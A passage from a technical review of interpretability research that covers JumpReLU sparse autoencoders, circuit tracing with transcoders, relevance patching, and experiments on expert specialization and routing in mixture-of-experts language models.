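In their experiments, K is 1 if the score lies within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only inputs with scores in this window affect the threshold.

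Averaged over data, this surrogate estimates a true derivative, the boundary term, which is the density of scores at the threshold, p(θ), times the jump in the loss. An input that drops below the threshold loses the feature's contribution to the reconstruction and saves one penalty, so

```
derivative of the average loss = p(θ) × (average rise in squared error − λ)
```

Suppose θ is 0.5, p(θ) is 0.3 and λ is 0.2. For inputs at the threshold, the other features leave a residual of 0.6 along this feature's direction. Turning the feature on, with an activation of 0.5, reduces the residual to 0.1 and the squared error from 0.36 to 0.01. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ is 0.3 × (0.35 − 0.2) = 0.045, which is positive, so training should lower the threshold.

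The surrogate multiplies θ by the slope of the squared error, without computing the difference between the two errors. This gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 for an input just above the threshold and 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 for one just below. About half the inputs in a narrow window lie on each side of the threshold, so the average is 0.35, which is the correct rise in squared error. This is the trapezoidal rule that ReinMax uses, and it is exact here because the squared error is quadratic.

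Increasing the window's width, ε, reduces the variance of the estimate but increases its bias. If ε is 0.001, only about three tokens in 10,000 fall inside the window. Tokens above the threshold push the threshold up and those below push it down, so if exactly three fall inside, there is a one in eight chance that all of them lie above and the update has the wrong sign. If ε is 0.1, about 300 tokens contribute and the estimate varies much less. But the window then runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and includes many inputs that would not be affected by a small change in the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several widths and found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers, for activations scaled to a mean square of 1.

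Only the thresholds receive this estimate. The encoder's weights also influence which features cross their thresholds, but they get no gradient from the penalty, so only the reconstruction loss trains them. As in ordinary top-k routing, their gradient leaves out their effect on the selection.

Only training uses the surrogate, so researchers can evaluate the finished autoencoder without considering how it learned its thresholds. JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B more accurately than an earlier gated design at every level of sparsity, and at least as accurately as TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest scores. Human and automated raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. These tests support the training method, but they don't show that the language model itself computes with the features.

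Both designs remained in use in 2025 and 2026. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trains JumpReLU autoencoders on specialized text and repeats the density argument. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) penalizes the difference between the number of active features and a target, instead of the number itself. When it added noise to the scores, the number fell as low as 122 against a target of 256, whereas TopK fixes the number by construction. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) combines a ReLU with top-k selection.

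### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder describes a model's state at one point. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders to show how features affect one another. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature takes the model's state at one layer as input and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The features use JumpReLUs and are trained with a sparsity penalty that is smoother than a count of active features.

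Replacing every feed-forward layer of an 18-layer language model with these features preserved the most likely next token on about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local copy of the model. They record the original attention patterns and the divisors in the normalization layers, keep both fixed, and add a correction wherever the features' reconstruction is wrong. The corrections guarantee that the copy matches the original model's outputs exactly, so this match is not evidence for the explanation.

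In the backward pass, stop-gradients block the signal through the attention patterns, the normalization divisors and the original feed-forward layers, whose work the features now represent. What remains is linear. The effect of one feature on another is

```
edge = activation of the source feature
       × derivative of the target feature's score with respect to the source
```

and a target's score is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. These edges make up an attribution graph.

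Suppose an attention head attends to a token with weight 0.6. Two features on that token have activations 2 and 1, and each unit of activation adds 1.5 to the target's score before scaling by the attention weight. The edges from the features to the target are then 1.8 and 0.9, and the target's score is 2.7. With attention frozen, removing the stronger feature lowers the score to 0.9. But if that feature also caused the head to attend to the token, removing it might lower the attention weight to 0.2. The weaker feature would then contribute only 0.3, so the score would fall by 2.4 instead of 1.8.

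The omission can hide how a model selects its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

The corrections also limit tracing, because they appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no causes of their own. In one case, the model refused a malware request with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In a more typical graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% for the same prompt when each layer had a separate transcoder.

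Graphs also show only active features by default. If a model answers a question because a "can't answer" feature stayed off, the graph doesn't show what suppressed that feature.

### Testing the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues test a graph by changing a feature's contribution in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit did not change, which fits the graph's separate path for the approximate size of the sum.

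The tests also keep attention frozen, so they automatically confirm a direct edge from feature A to feature B, as the researchers acknowledge. The more informative test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as predicted. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the local copy in the same way, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers.

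These results support the graphs as rough maps of cause and effect over short distances. The case studies are more lenient tests because the researchers usually changed groups of features together, often by more than their full activation, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Transcoders learn to match a layer's outputs, but attribution graphs depend on how those outputs change with the inputs. In Gemma 3 4B, the derivatives of a transcoder and of the layer it replaced had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Almost all of this similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons of the original layer. The other features alone reached about 0.05, and most did not reappear in a transcoder retrained from a different random start.

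Using the layer's own most active neurons instead raised the similarity by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers, closing most of the gap to the best score possible with so few components. So a graph edge can be the exact derivative of the transcoder and still describe the original layer poorly. The study compared derivatives and didn't repeat the interventions of Ameisen and colleagues. It also examined cross-layer transcoders only briefly. In those transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least, which suggests that their connections to later layers may not exist in the original model.

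*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library for building the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that reads images, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to one that generates images. DifFRACT also freezes attention for each prompt, so its graphs have the same gap.

### Altered gradients that predict interventions

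Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea without training a replacement model. It changes the gradient used in attribution patching by holding attention weights, normalization divisors and part of each activation function constant in the backward pass.

The SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, shows why this can help. At an input of −2, the sigmoid is about 0.12 and the output is −0.24. Setting the input to 0 raises the output to 0. The true slope at −2 is −0.09, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.18. The altered rule holds the sigmoid at 0.12 and predicts a rise of 0.24, which is correct. It uses the slope of the straight line from the current point to zero, which makes it suitable for estimating the effect of removing an input. It is less accurate for other changes. Raising the input to 2 increases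 the output by 2, but the rule predicts an increase of 0.48.

Jafari and colleagues compared these predictions with the measured effects of interventions on 100 pairs of prompts like the John-and-Mary example. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other models they tested, most clearly for feed-forward outputs and the model's running internal state. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP only to find candidate neurons for subject–verb agreement, then tests them by intervention.

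Shabalin and Piotrowski used RelP to build graphs of neurons in the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model Gemma 4. Each layer has a shared expert, which runs on every token, and routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. On 23 short prompts, the shared expert accounted for more than half the influence in most layers, and one or two routed experts usually accounted for most of the rest. The researchers call these findings preliminary and suggest that the attribution method may understate the routed experts' influence. One possible reason is that a gradient leaves out a component's effect on which experts run.

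They also advise against using current transcoders on MoE models. The layer they tested in a Qwen model already has 131,584 neurons, half the number of features in a typical transcoder, and their transcoder captured only about a quarter of those neurons.

Replacing true derivatives does not by itself make an explanation unreliable. Guided backpropagation and RelP both do it, but RelP's scores predict the result of a stated intervention, which researchers can run to find where the scores are wrong. The JumpReLU surrogate also estimates a stated quantity, which can be checked by moving a threshold slightly and measuring the average loss over many inputs. Circuit tracing defines its edges just as precisely, as effects with attention held fixed, but interventions support them mainly over a few layers. Guided backpropagation made no comparable prediction about the class score, and its sharp pictures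 made it look more reliable than it was.

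## What experts and routing statistics show about behavior

For every token and layer of an MoE model, a researcher can record which experts ran. Whether this record explains what the model did with the token depends on how often each expert runs, what its output contains, and what changes when someone removes or replaces it.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. Suppose an expert runs on 95% of the tokens that come just before a city's name, and its output adds 2 to the score of "Paris". The rest of the model puts "Paris" 6 points ahead of its only rival. The probability of "Paris" is then 99.97% with the expert and 99.75% without it. The expert runs often and its output is easy to read, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Another expert that rarely runs could decide the answer on the few tokens where two words are almost tied.

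### Neurons and labels that people can read

A single neuron in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether neurons inside experts respond to fewer concepts. They trained simple classifiers to recognize each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of LaTeX or computer code, from only 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough, that neuron responds largely to that concept, whereas a concept that requires dozens is spread over many neurons, which probably respond to other concepts too.

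In the MoE models among the 12 tested, a single neuron was often nearly enough for the classifier. Models without experts fell furthest behind the MoE models when the classifier could use only one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than OLMo-7B, which has no experts and seven times as many active parameters. The neurons were cleaner in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts, than in Mixtral, which runs 2 of 8.

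Part of this advantage may come from the comparison method. For each concept, the researchers kept the best layer and, in MoE models, the best expert. With 16 layers of 64 experts, OLMoE had 1,024 chances at a high score, while a model without experts had one per layer. Each expert's classifier also used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the tokens were already partly sorted. The results show that most of the tested concepts have a clean neuron somewhere, but they don't establish that most neurons are clean.

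Herbst and colleagues then labeled whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages where its output, multiplied by the gate weight, was largest, and the three words that this output promoted most. A language model summarized these in one sentence. The same model used that sentence to judge whether the expert was active in each of 20 new passages, half of which were positive examples. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms). According to these labels, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, another in a late layer completes the rules of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3 completes the names of Iranian provinces and counties.

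They conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, not in broad subjects such as biology or in particular tokens. To support this, they divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. This shows that the experts' outputs are narrow, but an expert on a narrow topic, such as bees and honey (one of the fine-grained themes they mention), would give the same result.

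Their causal test uses prompts written to fit an expert's label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run on "the" and promote "room". They tested 30 OLMoE experts with 20 prompts each. In most cases, the expert's contribution to the target word's score was the largest in its layer or among the eight largest. But OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so ranking in the top eight may show little more than that the expert ran. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. The test supports the labels as descriptions of when an expert runs and what it writes. It can't show whether the model would have produced "room" without the expert, because the researchers calculated contributions from the outputs without removing any experts.

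### Several specialties in one expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that a single topic rarely describes an expert. They used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for narrow topics and estimated which 20 features mattered most to each expert's selection. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one specialty would have all 20 features in one group. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so an expert's features are somewhat related but cover many subjects. For example, one expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

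They suggest two reasons. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. Load balancing may also split a subject across experts, because a small batch of text covers few subjects and the router must still spread the batch's tokens over all the experts. The second reason is less convincing for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects.

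Lasy and colleagues also retested the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues. When half the passages are positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 0.67, so 0.8 is only 0.13 above that baseline. The retest used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, for which always answering "yes" gives 0.26, and the scorer accepted only a match in context.

| Method | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
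| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Labels from the passages with the largest outputs | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Descriptions built from features | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The retest measures when the router selects an expert, but the original labels describe where the expert's output is largest. An expert that runs on many tokens but has a small output on most of them could therefore score badly even if its label is accurate. Neither version of the test measures the expert's effect on the model's answer.

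### A core of experts used across subjects

Some experts run regardless of the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains. They recorded the scores from the routers of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B at the last token of each question. In each layer, they selected the experts that ranked in the top k in more than 80% of the domains and kept those with the highest and steadiest ranks. This "Standing Committee" had one to five members per layer and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

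The last token of an exam question is an odd place to look for subject knowledge, because if every prompt ends with the same word, such as "Answer", the router processes the same token in chemistry and in law. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages. They again found small committees of experts, which received 12% to 66% of the routing weight, so the concentration isn't limited to exams.

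However, the committees for the two kinds of text had mostly different members. The published tables list committees for 14 layers on both kinds, and only 8 of the 28 members for web text also appear in the exam committee for the same layer. Chance would give about one. So a few core experts carry over between kinds of text, but the researchers' term "domain-invariant" is too strong.

Wang and colleagues also noticed that words such as "what", "suppose" and "the" consistently go to committee members, while technical terms spread over many experts. They infer that the committee handles reasoning and grammar. But routing "suppose" to an expert doesn't show that the expert reasons.

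In a more informative experiment, the researchers blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the remaining weights. The share of correct exam answers fell from 39% to 12% with layer 2's committee blocked, 9% with layer 10's and 3% with layer 26's, even though layer 10's committee is a single expert. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. With layer 26's committee blocked, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had evidently lost more than subject knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically block random experts, or other experts used equally often, for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that these experts matter, but not that they matter because they belong to a committee.

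### Do routing statistics predict the effect of removal?

Engineers who shrink MoE models often delete the experts that run least or have the smallest outputs, assuming these matter least. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested this assumption on single tokens in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used four statistics: how often an expert runs, the average size of its activations, how much its activations vary, and its average gate weight when it runs.

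The researchers ran 60 tests, one for each combination of four statistics, five layers and three models. Each test used 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position, they ranked the experts that had run by the statistic, set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, and measured how much the loss rose. They then did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic indicates an expert's importance, the loss should rise more when the highest-ranked expert is removed.

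Each result is a Cohen's d, the average difference between the two rises divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The values ranged from −0.13 to 0.22, and none passed both required significance tests after correction for the number of comparisons.

As a control, they ranked experts by their gate weight on the token itself. In OLMoE's last layer, this gave a d of 0.231, which they cite as proof that the method can detect a real effect. But the largest of the 60 values, 0.222 in Qwen's last layer, is almost identical. They dismissed it because a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036. The control's p-value on that test was 0.019, which is also above its corrected threshold of 0.01. With 200 tokens, a true effect of 0.2 would pass the main threshold less than half the time.

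The results contain signs of a weak relationship. For average activation size, d was positive in 14 of 15 tests, with a mean of about 0.065. Chance would rarely produce this if the tests are independent. But if the differences are normally distributed, an effect of that size means that the expert with the higher average is the more important one about 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance for explaining a single token.

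The gate weight on the token itself was not much more informative. The ratio of two experts' gate weights was at most weakly correlated with the difference in their effects on the loss (rank correlations of −0.08 to 0.20). In Qwen, experts with higher gate weights changed the layer's output more (correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 across the 60 experts), but the size of that change was only loosely related to its effect on the word scores (0.08 to 0.39).

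Most removals do little because the rest of the model makes up for one weakened layer. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts in one layer at one position. In the early and middle layers, the average loss rose by at most 0.083. In the last layer, the average rose by 0.431. The median rise there was below 0.02, but the loss rose by at least 2.6 for the worst-affected 5% of tokens. A few tokens therefore depend heavily on the last layer's experts, and averages over a large text don't show this.

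Removing experts from many layers does more damage. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked the ten most important experts for geography questions. The average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank fell by 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 76% in OLMoE. They attribute Qwen's smaller drop to its greater depth and shared expert, but comparing two models can't separate these causes.

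Li and colleagues also ran Qwen with fewer experts. With only the shared expert, the correct answer was among the ten most likely words for 3% of questions. Adding the highest-scoring routed expert raised this to 82%, and using all four routed experts raised it to 85%. An explanation that lists the four as equal causes would therefore be misleading, because the other three added little.

### Steering a model toward an expert

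Researchers can also make the router favor an expert and see what the model does. In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) looked for mathematics experts in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They used gradients to find the most influential tokens in mathematics questions, then picked the expert that ran often and mainly on those tokens. Tripling its router weight improved every model's score on a sample of questions, by 3% to 45%.

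This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that models often don't take better routes. But Do and colleagues compared each steered model only with the original, so we can't tell whether the benefit came from the chosen expert or from changing the routes at all.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, steered two kinds of router in small language models. A cosine router represents tokens and experts as directions in a shared space and selects the experts closest to the token. The researchers steered it by adding the target expert's direction to the token's, and steered an ordinary linear router by adding a constant to the expert's score. Cosine steering raised the probability of words about time by 107%, and linear steering raised that of place words by 293%. Both routers can therefore be steered, but the two figures aren't comparable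 because the word categories differ. The cosine router's advantage is that researchers can find an expert's role from its direction without first running prompts through the model.

In a broader test of the cosine router on 44 prompts, the median rise for time words was 321%. Some prompts, such as "The recipe calls for", had nothing to do with time. A rise on those prompts shows that the expert can produce time words, but not that the model normally relies on it for them.

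Blocking an expert tests that more directly. When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked the router from selecting an expert for time words, the probability of those words on relevant prompts fell by 34%. Blocking an expert for place words lowered their probability by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because each layer runs about 12 of its 1,024 experts, so a random one would seldom have been running. Blocking experts for number words and for connectives such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because they rarely ran on the test prompts. Their labels described their outputs well but didn't explain the model's predictions on those prompts.

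These models have 76 to 84 million parameters. Each expert reads one direction in the model's internal state and writes another, so it is far simpler than an expert in a large model. Even so, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged that only about 15% of the experts had outputs with a single clear meaning.

### Tracing facts to one expert

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, started from a behavior and searched for the experts responsible for it. For one prompt, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured how far the model's score for the true answer, "Virginia", exceeded its score for a false one, "Milan". Adding random noise to the tokens that name the road reduced this difference.

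Next, they restored one part of the model at a time to its value from the run without noise. If the noise cut the lead from 4 to 1 and restoring a part raised it to 1.9, that part would have a "rescue" of 0.9. They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice. They chose layer 44 and its expert 69 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and layer 19 and its expert 6 in Mixtral.

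| Restored part | Rescue in Qwen3 | Rescue in Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MoE layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Chosen expert only | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Chosen expert compared with other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounted for about half of its layer's effect. It still had an advantage of 0.19 when the researchers compared it with an expert of similar gate weight and made the two changes equally large. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out. The effect came from the pair of experts the router selected, whose rescue was 0.30 higher than that of randomly chosen pairs.

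Restoring expert 69's output from a different fact gave a rescue of −0.03, so the output carried information about which fact the model recalled. Knowing only that the expert ran is almost no help in identifying the fact, because it ran on 116 of the 128 test facts. The average rescue was 1.24 when the subject was an administrative location, 1.07 for countries and 0.02 for genres, although each average covers only six or seven facts.

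The claim is limited because restoring expert 69 never made the true answer the model's most likely next word, and other active experts sometimes had larger effects. Lu and colleagues also kept the routes frozen, so they did not test whether another expert could take over.

### Routers that keep a record

The router's decision also needs an explanation, and one design builds part of it into the model. In *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) gave each token a list of 128 numbers that only the routers can read. Every layer adds something to the list, and the model records each addition.

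Suppose the list favors expert 5 over expert 9 by 0.9 in some layer. The record can divide this exactly into, say, 0.5 from layer 3, 0.6 from layer 7 and −0.2 from layer 8. In two model families with about 1.4 billion parameters, the design increased computation by less than 1%. Removing the list's contribution changed which pair of experts the routers selected in 88% of decisions in one family and 70% in the other.

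The record is exact only for the part of the decision that passes through the list. The router also reads the token's ordinary internal representation, and Javat and Kazakov say that the record is "not a complete causal explanation". They deleted individual additions, reran the rest of the model and measured how much the router's preference changed. The recorded contributions had rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.82 with these changes. Scores that also used gradients correlated more strongly, at 0.77 and 0.89, because an addition can change what later layers compute as well as what the router reads directly. Even a complete record would explain why an expert ran without showing how it affected the answer.

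### Consistent routing and what training left out

Ordinary training never runs the experts the router doesn't select for a token, so a router could learn to send one type of token to the same expert every time, even though another would work equally well. This is an inference from how training works, and none of these studies set out to test it.

Suppose two experts could learn to handle dates equally well, but the first happens to score slightly higher early in training. It runs, receives the gradients and improves, and its score rises further. By the end it runs on every date, and a researcher could fairly call it the date expert. Removing it would hurt the model's handling of dates, because the second expert never learned about them. The consistent routing and the harm from removal show where training put the ability, but they don't show that it had to go there.

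Some of the interventions give evidence about whether another expert could take over in the finished model. Ternovtsii and Bilak's blocking experiments come closest to testing this, because the router can replace the blocked expert with another. The probabilities of time and place words still fell, so the substitutes did not fully make up for the loss. Wang and colleagues also shifted the routing weight to the remaining experts, but without adequate controls. Engmann and colleagues replaced experts' outputs with zeros. Their results show that the model can often do without an expert, but not that another expert would work equally well in its place.

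Interventions on a finished model can't show whether training could have given the task to a different expert. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model several times from different starting weights and compare which experts processed which tokens. The seed-dependent routing in *VER* supports the idea that the task could have gone to a different expert, though only for a small robot-control router. For large language models, researchers would also need to force some tokens to a different expert from the start of training and check whether the model ends up equally good.
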